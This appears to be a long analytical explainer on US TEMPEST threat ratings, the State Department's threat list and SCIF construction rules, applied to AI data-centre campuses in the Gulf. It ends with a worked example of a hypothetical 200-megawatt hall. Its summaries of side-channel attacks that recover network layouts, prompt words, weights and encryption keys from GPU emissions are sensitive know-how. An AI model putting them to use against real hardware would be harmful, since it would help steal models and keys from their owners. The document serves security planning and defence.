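# Host-country threat ratings for AI compute campuses in the Gulf and other foreign states

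## Leaking signals, model weights and why the country matters

Compromising emanations are unintended electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic signals from equipment that can disclose the information it processes. The US government calls the study and control of these signals TEMPEST. Anyone collecting them has to get near the equipment, or near something connected to it, so the government takes a facility's host country into account. It rates foreign locations as high, medium or low threat environments and sets stricter requirements for facilities where the threat is greater.

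This system usually covers embassies, military bases and defence contractors. Companies and governments are now building very large AI data centres, or campuses, in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other states, and the machines in them may hold some of the most valuable software in the world. The US government classifies its country ratings, and no rating of an AI campus is publicly known, so any claim about how the criteria would apply to a campus in a named country has to be inferred from the public criteria.

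### Whom the rules bind

The US rules on emanations do not by themselves apply to commercial data centres. The main public text is *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), an instruction from NSTISSC, the interagency committee that then set policy for securing national security systems. The National Security Agency later released it with heavy redactions. It covers only national security systems, and it binds federal departments and agencies and their agents, including contractors, consultants and licensees.

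A 2004 instruction with the same number and title is now in use. Under the Defense Department's current inspection checklist, which cites that instruction and is reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), inspectors are to consider TEMPEST at every location outside the continental United States and at selected locations inside. Whether a site then needs countermeasures depends on its location and the classification of the information it processes. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (2007) also covers some sensitive but unclassified information, though it still applies only to systems that handle Defense Department information and the people who run them.

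A company that trains a commercial model for commercial customers handles none of this, so the rules apply to its campus only by analogy unless a contract, a licence or an agreement between governments imposes them. The defence procurement rules already provide a way to do this by contract. Under the section *Compromising emanations*, the office that needs the work tells the contracting officer which TEMPEST standard applies, how to mark and inspect the equipment, and until what date its accreditation counts as current. A campus that took on such work would have to provide those protections only for that work, and could leave a neighbouring hall unchanged.

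The word "licensees" in the 1993 instruction probably means only firms that handle national security information under a government licence. A company that merely holds a licence to export chips is not obviously covered, although the government could make emanation terms a condition of an export licence.

### How equipment leaks

Signals leave a machine by three paths. The most familiar is radiation through the air. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), explain how this works in a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Clocks, voltage regulators and memory-refresh circuits on the card radiate all the time. When the card runs a neural network, each burst of memory access changes the strength of that radiation. In simplified form the signal at the antenna is a product,

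$$s_{EM}(t) = s_{carrier}(t) \cdot s_{DNN}(t),$$

where the first factor is the background emission and the second is the pattern of activity that the network causes. AM radio works in much the same way. The carrier is of no interest to a collector, who wants the variation in it.

The second path is conduction. A chip's power draw varies with what it is computing, and some of that variation can travel back along the supply cable. A vendor's guide, Strategic Solutions Unlimited's *What is TEMPEST?*, warns that signals can also follow metal pipes and vents out of a building, which is why builders ground the pipes and fit the vents with waveguides that interrupt the signal. A wide perimeter may help less against conduction than against radiation, because the cable or pipe crosses the perimeter.

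The third path is sound, since electrical parts and cooling fans make noise that can change with the load. This path is the least explored of the three for AI hardware, and none of the experiments described below relied on it.

NSTISSC defines inspectable space as the three-dimensional space around equipment where interception is impractical, or where someone has legal authority to find and remove a device that could intercept signals. TEMPEST work aims to keep compromising emanations inside that space. A facility can do this by weakening the signal, with shielding or equipment that emits less, or by controlling more of the surrounding ground.

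The Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), a qualified US government employee appointed by a department or agency, draws the boundary. NSTISSC asks for three continuous years of TEMPEST experience, including at least one year evaluating working facilities. The CTTA reviews the site and recommends the most cost-effective countermeasure that will contain the emanations, and a different official decides whether to adopt it. A review can also end with no countermeasure. A private company cannot appoint a CTTA, so a purely commercial campus has nobody authorized to conduct the official review.

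### Why a state would want the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a model takes a great deal of data and computing, but anyone who copies the weights can run it without repeating that work. Because the owner still has the original after a theft, they may not notice it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the critical point to defend because a thief who has them can use or abuse the model almost without restraint.

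That report shaped the field's vocabulary. Irregular, a co-author's company, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack, ranked attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, and defined five security levels to match. Emanations are one route among many, and a state that can recruit an employee or break into the network may not need to intercept them.

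Later work has concentrated on the top level, Security Level 5 or SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposed a national programme to reach it. The fullest account so far of what that would involve is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. To protect against the "most capable states", it asks defenders to plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The draft also considers motives beyond copying a model. The drafters expect a frontier model's greatest value to lie increasingly in automating AI research inside the company that owns it, which gives a rival state reason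 to sabotage the model as well as steal it.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier framework to the methods and know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five new levels. Some of that knowledge can escape in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and shielding a computer hall does not prevent someone from discussing it in a restaurant.

The SL5 draft openly adapts the US construction standards for a SCIF, a facility accredited for the most closely held US intelligence. It replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", and the government accreditor with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The draft calls for radio-frequency shielding, power conditioning to guard against analysis of the supply line, walls that muffle sound, and shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models.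 It is voluntary and at version 0.1, but it shows that security staff from the AI industry think emanations are worth building against.

### What experiments have recovered

Researchers have recovered a neural network's layout (the number, type and size of its layers) from farther away than any other part of it. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) inferred the layout from a GPU's magnetic field, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the sensor had to sit on the power cable inside the machine. Their own attack worked from up to 6 metres away and through walls. Across five high-end consumer GPUs, they identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%, but they did not try to recover the weights. The text that passes through a model can also leak. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a probe against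 the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small language model. They identified which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing with 97.2% accuracy, and they recovered the general meaning of users' prompts.

Weights are much harder to extract. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted them from a two-layer network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, with a probe at the chip. It also found traces of a small language model's weights in the radiation from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, at 100 centimetres and through glass. That result took two million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and wanted only the eighth. *Kraken* describes exploiting the leak at a distance as not yet practical. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and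 colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. Even a working approximation took 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer network, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million.

None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator, let alone one running beside thousands of others. Horvath and colleagues note that parallel computation generally adds noise, and that metal shielding would stop the leakage at a distance. The networks tested were also tiny compared with frontier models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The published research therefore gives very little support to the idea that someone outside the fence could copy a frontier model from signals leaking through the air.

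However, the adversary in the SL5 draft is by definition ahead of published research, and some secrets in a data centre are far smaller than a set of weights. In the same noise-free simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a complete key for AES, a standard encryption method. If a company encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, a state that can collect the encrypted copy needs only the key. Recovering a key from real data-centre hardware would be harder than the simulation suggests, and none of these papers tried it. Still, the key seems a more plausible target than the weights, and the SL5 draft names theft of both weights and cryptographic keys as the threat its facility rules should meet. A customized version of an openly available model is also a smaller target because, as Horvath and colleagues observe, one common fine-tuning method changes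 only a small share of the weights.

The experiments barely cover conduction. None measured what reaches a substation or a pipe several hundred metres from a computer hall, so the distances above set no upper limit on how far signals can leak by conduction.

### What changes abroad

Inside the United States, a company that suspects a van across the road contains a receiver can call the police or the FBI, who want the collector caught and have the power to search the van. The second half of the definition of inspectable space depends on that power. Abroad, the host state holds it, and a US company can rely on it outside its own walls only as far as the host allows.

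The host country may itself collect the campus's signals. It would need no cover story to be nearby, since its own agencies and companies may own the land, run the power supply and carry the data. Good relations with Washington do not rule this out. In 1995 NSTISSC replaced the FBI's general list of threatening countries with a TEMPEST list based on each foreign government's ability and motivation to collect emanations from the US government. Some names are legible through the redactions in the released copy, including France, Germany, Israel and Japan as well as China. The list is more than thirty years old. No Gulf state is among the legible names, but several entries remain blacked out, so the list may still include one.

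A host may also tolerate collection by a third-country service, meaning an intelligence service that belongs to neither the host nor the United States. Such a service may already have people and equipment in the country, and the host may value its relations with that service's government too much to interfere. The host can allow the collection simply by not looking for it, without giving any help.

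The host may instead want to protect the campus but be unable to. A passive receiver is hard to find because it transmits nothing, and the one that Xiao and colleagues describe can be hidden in a backpack. Regularly searching the area around a large site takes trained people and specialised equipment that a small security service may not have.

These cases call for different remedies. A promise to police the surrounding land could help a good deal if the host has merely been ignoring collection by others. That promise is worth little if the host is doing the collecting, so protection has to come from the building or from a right for American inspectors to search the surrounding land themselves. A willing but weak host needs equipment and training before it can do much to keep its promise. The three cases can look identical from inside the campus, because a receiver found on the next plot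 of land rarely shows who put it there or who knew about it.

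## How the United States rates foreign locations

People inside a campus can seldom tell who is listening outside it, so its designers have to start from someone else's assessment of the country. Two US assessments bear on emanations. Under the TEMPEST instruction, the National Security Agency (NSA) sorts foreign locations into high, medium and low threat environments. The State Department keeps the Security Environment Threat List (SETL), a classified list that rates each diplomatic post abroad for several kinds of threat, including technical threat, which comes from devices and signal collection rather than recruited people. The two systems use different scales, so their "high" ratings may not be equivalent.

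### The TEMPEST threat environments

The 1993 instruction provides for the National Manager, who is the director of the NSA, to assess the TEMPEST threat each year. NSTISSC circulated this assessment as Annex A to the instruction. Its main readers were CTTAs, the officials who review facilities, because the threat environment partly determines which ones they have to review.

The NSA has released part of the 13 March 1995 version. In the covering memo, Vice Admiral J. M. McConnell, then the director, told recipients to destroy the previous version, which dated from June 1991 and had been updated once, that September. The yearly schedule was evidently not strictly followed, since the first new annex appeared more than fifteen months after the instruction of November 1993.

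The released text states that the threat varies outside the United States, and it names high, medium and low threat environments. The NSA blacked out almost everything that distinguishes them. Little of the high threat definition is legible beyond the words "equipment" and "United States". The medium threat definition ends with the condition "if a [redacted] exploitation were discovered". The low threat definition begins "in which a close" and ends with the same condition. A half-legible sentence in the instruction's opening section mentions "political risks" and "intelligence capabilities within the targeted country" as factors.

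Any fuller definition has to be inferred. The drafters probably considered both whether an intelligence service in the country could collect emanations and what the service or its government would lose if it were caught. The condition about discovery suggests the second consideration, and a fragment of the passage on threats inside the United States also mentions discovery. If so, a country could be rated low even if its intelligence service could collect emanations, because its government has too much at stake in Washington to risk exposure. The word "close" does not confirm this reading, because it could come from a phrase about close relations or one about collecting at close range.

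In September 1995, NSTISSC sent out pen-and-ink changes to replace every reference in the original instruction to the National Security Threat List, the FBI's list of threatening countries. The changes amended two lines in the definition of a high threat environment and none in the definitions of medium and low. A high rating therefore seems to have depended partly on whether a listed country was involved, perhaps by governing the location or having a strong presence there.

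Annex A also lists the factors behind the ratings, again mostly blacked out. The legible phrases concern "vulnerabilities and exploitation potential" and intelligence services that target a "presence", presumably the American one. The next seven pages, which the NSA withheld entirely, probably contain the ratings. One surviving sentence ends by stating that the threat is low. That might be the default rating for countries the annex does not list, but too much of the sentence is missing to be sure.

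The rating does not decide a facility's treatment by itself. In Annex B, NSTISSC lists six factors that a CTTA has to weigh:

- the facility's location
- the volume of information it processes
- the sensitivity of that information
- how long the information stays valuable
- physical control of the site
- the emanations of the equipment

The location factor includes the country's threat level and the facility's distance from the establishments of countries that could pose a technical threat. Reviews of two buildings in the same city can therefore lead to different recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration followed the same scheme when it adopted the instruction for its own facilities, and its order describes location as including "analysis of threat data".

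In 2004 the Committee on National Security Systems, NSTISSC's successor, replaced the 1993 instruction with CNSSI 7000. AFISRA (2011), an Air Force intelligence agency, listed CNSSI 7000 among the national policies that its TEMPEST programme followed, and the checklist on STIG Viewer cites it "as amended". Outsiders have only the 1993 text, so they cannot tell whether the definitions of the three environments changed. The public evidence on this system describes the 1990s and is relevant today only if the later version resembles the earlier one.

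### The countries that collect

Annex A rates locations, while Annex C, which NSTISSC issued on 19 September 1995, lists governments that might collect intelligence. A host country with no collection programme of its own would not belong in Annex C, but it could still be a high threat environment if capable foreign intelligence services operate there.

This list replaced the FBI's. NSTISSC had relied on the FBI's list in 1993 as the best source available, although the FBI had compiled it without considering whether a country could exploit emanations. The committee's TEMPEST Advisory Group agreed on the change, and the NSA's INFOSEC Threat Office did the research.

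NSTISSC's two descriptions of the listed countries do not quite agree. According to the covering memo, the countries have shown hostile intentions towards US interests and are known to exploit emanations. The legible part of the annex refers only to countries with the capability. A damaged footnote, introduced by an asterisk, refers to those "known to have" done something involving TEMPEST against US interests, but no asterisk is visible beside any legible name. If only some countries had an asterisk, the others were listed for their capability, and being listed does not prove that a country ever attacked an American facility.

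Those names come from Cryptome, a website that publishes government documents. It lightened photocopies of the released pages until some of the text under the censor's crayon showed through. Cryptome gives nine names without reservation: China, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Taiwan. It puts a question mark beside six more: Bulgaria, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Norway, Poland and Slovakia.

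Most of the nine were on friendly terms with Washington. The FBI's list for 1999–2000, as reproduced by Cryptome, contains China, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Taiwan, Vietnam, Yugoslavia and the Serb-controlled part of Bosnia. The comparison is rough because the FBI's list is four years newer, but it suggests how much the criterion matters. A list that takes technical ability into account can include France and Germany, which a list of hostile states leaves out.

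No Gulf state appears among the legible names, but Russia is missing too, although Cryptome notes that it has TEMPEST capabilities, so the blacked-out entries could still include Gulf states. One of those entries begins with S, which could equally be Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Switzerland, Syria or South Korea. Even a complete copy would not show whether the Gulf states have the capability today, since they have had three decades to buy or build it.

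### The Security Environment Threat List

The State Department has rated its overseas posts since at least 1994, when its rules mentioned a "DS Composite Threat List" that identified posts with a critical or high human intelligence threat. DS is the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the department's security service. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2015), by the 1990s the bureau's staff were rating every post in the world from critical to low, covering technical vulnerability as well as terrorism, crime and political instability. They worked with the intelligence agencies and with diplomats abroad. The purpose was to decide where to send people and money first.

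The SETL works similarly. *Diplomatic Security* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how the bureau prepares it. Officials at each post fill in a questionnaire about security there. The bureau uses the answers to assign a level for each of six threats, and headquarters and the posts then pass the ratings back and forth until they are final. Four of the categories are political violence, terrorism, residential crime and nonresidential crime. GAO describes the other two only as classified, but they are almost certainly human intelligence and technical threat, because another US agency lists both as SETL categories on a public page.

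That agency is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates protection against foreign spying across the US government. According to its archived web page *Physical Security*, the center provides the intelligence community's input to the SETL for those two categories. The input matters because the State Department's analysts concentrate on violence. The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, Threat Investigations and Analysis Directorate* (2016) covers the directorate that assigns the levels. Seven regional teams of analysts there contribute to the list, but their office had decided not to join the intelligence community. An embassy can report burglaries and riots in a questionnaire, but its answers are unlikely to reveal much about a passive receiver across the street.

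Sources differ on who makes the final decision on threat levels. The inspector general says the directorate does, in consultation with the posts and the department's regional bureaus. GAO's *Diplomatic Security* (2017) says the Overseas Security Policy Board does. The board is a committee of agencies with staff abroad, chaired by the head of Diplomatic Security. The directorate probably prepares the levels for the board to approve, although neither source explains how they divide the work.

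The sources also differ on how often the list comes out. GAO in 2014 and the inspector general in 2016 both call it annual. The State Department's *Intelligence and Threat Analysis*, a web page since archived, says it comes out twice a year and counts only four categories. The counterintelligence centre calls the list "biannual", which normally also means twice a year. The schedule may have changed, or parts of the list may follow different schedules. Either way, the government can revise a rating several times while a large campus is under construction.

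Each category has four levels, which GAO defines by their impact on American diplomats: grave for critical, serious for high, moderate for medium and minor for low. The TEMPEST instruction has no critical level, so the two scales' top ratings are not equivalent. The SETL definitions fit an AI campus poorly, because a campus may have no diplomats in it and a company would bear the loss of a model's weights. The technical category may have a more specific definition that the government has not published.

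The Overseas Security Policy Board ties its security standards to these levels. The bureau also combines the levels for terrorism and political violence with other data to rank buildings for replacement. Those data include separate scores for the host country's willingness and capability to protect US facilities. GAO defines willingness as how far the host government will protect US staff and buildings and respond to requests for help. Capability depends on factors such as money, infrastructure and the readiness of the police and army. The bureau split what had been a single score into these two after the attacks on US facilities in September 2012.

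These scores concern physical attack, and GAO does not connect them with the technical rating, but the same distinction matters for emanations. A builder could not tell from a technical rating of "high" alone whether the danger comes from the host, a third-country service or both. GAO reported in 2017 that foreign collectors at US posts include both host nations and third parties.

The quality of the ratings is hard to judge from outside. In 2014 GAO found that the State Department did not use all available information when it set threat levels. For example, it ignored cases in which a post had found it necessary to exceed the standard protections. Two years later the department's OIG reported that the analysts' office estimated its taskings had grown about 300 percent since 2010, and that the office had no regular way of asking readers whether its assessments were useful. Both reviews dealt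 mainly with violence against staff and buildings and left the technical ratings largely unexamined. Those ratings depend more on secret intelligence than on anything an auditor can check at a post.

### How a site without a rating gets one

The SETL rates diplomatic posts, and a computing campus may be far from any of them. The rules for sites far from a post are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the manual for building SCIFs. Chapter 4 covers sites abroad that are not under a US ambassador's authority. It is the nearest analogue to rules for a commercial campus, though it does not bind commercial campuses.

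Under that chapter, builders choose their construction standard based on the SETL's technical rating for the city where they are building. If the city is not listed, they use the rating for the closest listed city in the same country. If only the capital is listed, its rating applies to the whole country.

The United Arab Emirates illustrates the rule, though this example does not reflect actual ratings. The United States has an embassy in Abu Dhabi and a consulate in Dubai. If the SETL lists both cities, a SCIF elsewhere in the country would take the rating of whichever was nearer. If it lists only Abu Dhabi, that city's rating would apply throughout the country, even to a site next door to the Dubai consulate. The rating of a city in another country would not apply, even if that city were nearer.

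The rule is simple to apply but coarse. A capital usually has dozens of embassies, any of which could host a listening post, while a desert campus may have none within many kilometres. The rule does not lower a campus's rating for that isolation, or raise it when the campus's neighbours are more worrying than the capital's.

Assessing individual sites removes some of this coarseness. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center asks officials to identify who else occupies shared and adjacent buildings. It also warns that extra countermeasures may be necessary where countries with a high or critical technical rating have a diplomatic presence. A country's SETL rating therefore affects both the standard for building there and how officials regard its embassies elsewhere.

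For emanations, the manual also requires a CTTA evaluating a SCIF for TEMPEST to consult a list from the NSA's information assurance staff for more specific information about the technical threat. The manual does not describe the list's contents. The list may descend from Annexes A and C, since the NSA produced the research for both, but no public document confirms this. If it does, a builder abroad needs the State Department's rating to choose the walls and the NSA's to decide about emanations, and the two ratings could conflict.

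Ratings also change after a building is finished. When the technical rating rises, an agency using space under an ambassador's authority must survey it against the stricter standards. The manual has no matching rule for other sites abroad. A company that applied these standards to a campus would have to set its own rule, perhaps by contract, for what happens if the host country's rating rises years after the campus opens.

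### Why the ratings are secret

Both the SETL and the NSA's list are classified. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules, a planning document that gives a SCIF's country or city together with its threat level normally carries the same classification as the threat list itself, and officials must protect discussions that link the two in the same way. The centre added a warning about this to the manual in 2012.

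The manual gives no reason for the rule, but the forms on which the NSA explained its redactions offer some guidance. To justify withholding the seven pages after Annex A, the NSA ticked two categories in the executive order on classification then in force. One covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and the other covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations. It left the box for foreign relations empty. The official grounds were therefore that the pages could expose what American intelligence knows and where American facilities are weak. The NSA did not cite embarrassment among allies, though someone probably considered it.

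These grounds also explain why linking a particular site to its threat rating is sensitive, even though the construction standards for each threat level and the existence of many buildings are public. Someone who learned a site's rating could look up what its builders were required to do and, more usefully, what they were not. A foreign intelligence service could also compare the rating with its own activities in the city and judge how much of that activity the Americans had noticed.

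The developer of an AI campus cannot infer anything from the absence of a published rating, because the government would keep quiet whether it had rated the location high, rated it low or never assessed it. A developer whose staff have no clearances cannot ask for the rating and design to it. Even within the government, few people may have access to it. The Federal Aviation Administration left the threat criteria out of its TEMPEST order because they were classified, and its staff had to take specific questions to designated security offices.

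The secrecy is especially awkward for joint ventures. NSTISSC marked both the 1993 instruction and Annex A as not releasable to foreign nationals. If today's documents have the same marking, an American company could not show the rating to a host-country partner, even one that owned the land and paid for the building. The partner would see requests for shielding or guards without the assessment behind them, and might reasonably guess that the assessment was about its own government.

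### How New Zealand and the United Kingdom do it

Other governments assess the same threat without a published scale of countries. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), sets out its rules in *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), a section of its security manual. An agency that deploys a system abroad for information classified Confidential or above must contact GCSB for help with a threat assessment, then install cabling and equipment according to the manual and any extra criteria from the assessment. The manual recommends the same steps for less sensitive systems abroad. Within New Zealand, the duty is narrower and depends on whether there are radio transmitters in or beside the facility.

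GCSB advises agencies to start early because cabling is expensive to replace, and good cabling will not need an upgrade if the threat rises. That advice would suit a campus well because computer halls contain so much cable. An assessment for each deployment can also take account of the actual site, which the SETL's city rule cannot. In American practice, however, a CTTA also examines individual facilities, which narrows the difference. Like the United States, New Zealand keeps key details secret, and its guide to assessing TEMPEST threats is a Confidential document for authorised staff only.

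British policy ties the need for emanation protection more to the geopolitical environment than to location. UK MOD's *Introduction of Emanation Protection Policy* (2025), a December notice to defence suppliers, explains that Britain relaxed its requirements after the Cold War and is tightening them because that environment has worsened. The new policy will gradually affect all Ministry of Defence contracts at Secret and above, and some at Official, the lowest tier. It covers acoustic, magnetic and quantum signals as well as electromagnetic ones, and disruption as well as eavesdropping.

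The UK MOD lets each project choose its countermeasures, whereas an American facility would start from the recommendation of a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA). The MOD also tells suppliers to think now about how they will find qualified people. Its notice contains no country ratings and no separate rule for sites abroad, so a supplier building in the Gulf would itself have to raise the question of location.

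## What each rating requires of a facility

The two American rating systems impose different duties. A location's TEMPEST threat environment determines whether a CTTA has to review a facility for leaking signals. Its technical rating on the SETL helps determine who may work on the construction site, where the materials come from, and whether inspectors search the finished space for listening devices. Because the systems are separate, a building with fairly relaxed construction rules could still need heavy shielding.

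### When a CTTA has to review a facility

NSTISSC set its strictest rule for high threat environments, where the CTTA reviews equipment that handles information at any level, from unclassified to top secret. Facilities there also need the highest level of countermeasures, so a review is less likely to end with no action than it is elsewhere.

The NSA blacked out the conditions for a review in medium threat environments. The one complete sentence still readable rules out countermeasures at facilities that process only unclassified information.

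In a low threat environment, the CTTA reviews facilities that process top secret information. Facilities that process secret information need a review only if they are within 200 metres of some kind of site connected with a listed country, or if they meet a second condition involving an "entity other than a federal department/agency". Too much of the text is missing to tell whether that entity is a contractor, a foreign partner or another tenant in the building. The legible text on low threat environments does not mention unclassified information.

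The word that would explain the 200-metre condition is also blacked out. Elsewhere in the instruction, NSTISSC refers to the "establishments" of such countries, so the condition probably covers embassies and may cover other premises that a foreign government controls. A remote desert campus would almost never meet the condition if only diplomatic buildings count, but it could if a state-owned contractor's compound next door also counts.

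When NSTISSC replaced the FBI's list with Annex C in 1995, it amended the 200-metre condition and one of the redacted conditions for medium environments. That redacted condition probably also involved a listed country, perhaps with its own distance.

The released text does not explain why NSTISSC chose 200 metres. Researchers have read a GPU's activity from 6 metres away. The 200-metre figure only triggers a review and is not evidence that anyone can intercept a GPU's signals from that distance.

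The US government does not normally classify a company's model weights. If a CTTA applied the instruction to a commercial campus by analogy and considered only the weights' classification, they would come under review only if the host country were rated high. In a medium environment they would fall under the exemption for unclassified information, and in a low one no legible rule would cover them.

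That reading takes the labels literally. Classification is supposed to reflect the damage that disclosure would do to national security, so an owner could instead choose a level for its weights on that basis. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach. Weights treated as top secret would need a review in a high or low environment, and almost certainly in a medium one too. If the owner treated them as secret, a low environment would require a review only under one of the two conditions above. The literal reading probably better predicts what the government would demand, but a careful owner has more reason to go by the value of the weights.

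A campus that also took on classified government work would lose the medium-environment exemption, at least for the part doing that work. Whether the rest of the campus lost it too would depend on whether "facility" means one hall or the whole site, and NSTISSC's instruction does not itself define the word.

The 2004 instruction may have changed these thresholds. The Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer, which cites the instruction, allows a regional military command to do a risk assessment for a whole theatre of operations instead of each site doing its own.

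### How the construction categories work

The building rules are in the SCIF specification. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued the current version, 1.5.1, in July 2021. That update revised only the chapter on allied staff, so the rules for sites abroad date back at least to the Center's March 2020 version.

Version 1.5.1 still governs, but the centre has said that it will publish a revision, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a note to contractors from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. The firm estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer, so a project that starts under version 1.5.1 may finish under the revision. The timetable for older SCIFs has also become less certain. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026) summarizes a January 2025 memo that required agencies to review all SCIFs by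 the end of 2025 and finish upgrades by the end of 2028. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the centre withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans in May 2026, which left contractors without a common deadline.

The specification covers a narrower set of buildings than the TEMPEST instruction. It implements *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on the intelligence agencies' SCIFs. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires a facility to be a SCIF only if it handles sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held intelligence. A hall that processed ordinary top secret data could therefore need a TEMPEST review without having to be a SCIF.

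The centre sorts buildings abroad by combining the location's technical rating with the building's own vulnerability:

- **Category I:** critical or high technical threat, high-vulnerability building
- **Category II:** high technical threat, low-vulnerability building
- **Category III:** low or medium technical threat, whatever the building

The table gives the main rules for sites outside a US ambassador's authority. Open storage means leaving classified material outside an approved safe when nobody is using it. Finish work includes closing up walls, fitting trim and painting.

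| Rule | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage | Avoid; agency head certifies the need; vault and 24-hour cleared US presence | Avoid; agency head certifies the need; 24-hour cleared US presence | 24-hour cleared US presence |
| Clearance for finish work | Top secret | Top secret | Secret |
| Start of surveillance of uncleared workers | Adjacent public or office areas, the SCIF itself or major utilities, whichever comes first | Same as Category I | The SCIF itself or major utilities, whichever comes first |
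| Random selection from general building materials | Up to 25% | Up to 25% | Up to 35% |
| Inspection of new SCIFs for listening devices | Mandatory | At the accrediting official's discretion | At the accrediting official's discretion |

At a high-threat location, a less vulnerable building moves the site from Category I to Category II. The builder no longer needs a vault for open storage, and the inspection becomes discretionary. The accrediting official can also relax some rules if other layers of security, such as a fence and access controls, already protect the site. The clearances for finish work and the limit on materials stay the same. Those change only in Category III, and only the location's rating, not better construction, can put a site there.

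The centre sometimes refers to "Category I countries", which is misleading because two buildings in the same high-threat city can belong to different categories. The specification uses the Overseas Security Policy Board's definitions of high and low vulnerability but does not reproduce them, so a developer cannot tell from the specification alone whether a windowless hall on its own fenced land would count as low-vulnerability.

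The scheme also leaves a low-vulnerability building at a critical-threat location without a category. Category I includes critical-threat locations only where the building is highly vulnerable, and Category II includes only high-threat locations. The drafters may have assumed that no building at a critical-threat location could count as low-vulnerability, or they may have overlooked the case. Category I is the safer reading, since other rules treat a critical rating as especially serious. For example, builders may not employ workers from a country with a critical technical rating or buy construction materials there, so if the host country had that rating, the materials would have to be imported.

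The same three categories apply to buildings under an ambassador's authority, with some different details. The Overseas Security Policy Board's standards also apply, and the stricter rule prevails where the two conflict. American guards at the construction site need top secret clearances if the building is under an ambassador's authority, but only secret clearances if it is not. A commercial campus is more like the second kind of site.

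No category guarantees protection against emanations. Builders have to design TEMPEST countermeasures into a SCIF from the start, but they install radio shielding in the walls only if the CTTA calls for it. A Category II hall could therefore have less shielding than a Category III hall if its equipment leaked less or its fence stood farther away. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), a guide by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals, but the specification is less demanding than that.

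### A 200-megawatt hall under two categories

Suppose a company voluntarily follows the rules and builds the same hall at two hypothetical locations. It builds to Category II at the first, where the technical rating is high and the building counts as low-vulnerability, and to Category III at the second, where the rating is low or medium. The company cannot grant government clearances, so "top secret" and "secret" here mean background checks of similar depth.

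The other assumptions are round numbers, not data from an actual campus:

- The computers draw 200 megawatts, at 100 kilowatts per rack, so there are 2,000 racks.
- Each rack takes up 10 square metres of floor, including aisles. The hall covers 20,000 square metres and measures 200 metres by 100.
- The hall is new, and all of it counts as protected space.
- At the peak, 1,500 people work on it. Of these, 300 do finish work and have the necessary clearances, and the other 1,200 have none.
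- One surveillance technician can watch ten uncleared workers. The specification sets no ratio.
- Work on the offices next door starts six months before work on the hall, with 200 uncleared workers.
- The hall needs 10,000 tonnes of general building materials.
- The weights stay on the machines day and night.

**Workforce.** The heaviest requirement in both categories is that US citizens and US firms do the general construction. The specification provides for foreign workers only at military facilities, so by default all 1,500 workers would be American, although large building sites in the Gulf usually rely on migrant labour. The company would also need 120 surveillance technicians at the peak, each with a top secret clearance and training in both surveillance and the building trades.

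The 300 finish workers need top secret clearances in Category II and secret clearances in Category III. The category can also affect when surveillance starts. In Category II it starts when work begins on the offices, which adds 20 technicians for six months, or 120 technician-months. In Category III it can wait until work begins on the hall or the major utilities. But with a hall this size, crews may well lay the power lines first, in which case surveillance would start just as early in Category III and save none of those technician-months.

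**Materials.** Random selection is meant to stop an intelligence service from knowing which items will go into the protected space. Cleared Americans pick items from a general delivery as soon as it arrives and move them to secure storage. As worded, the limit could mean a share of the general stock or a share of the hall's own materials.

If the percentage is a share of the stock, the company would have to order 40,000 tonnes to obtain 10,000 in Category II, and about 28,600 tonnes in Category III. It could use the rest in ordinary buildings on the campus, so the protected hall could be one of four similar halls in Category II, or one of three in Category III. If every hall needed protection, the campus would have no ordinary halls in which to use the rest.

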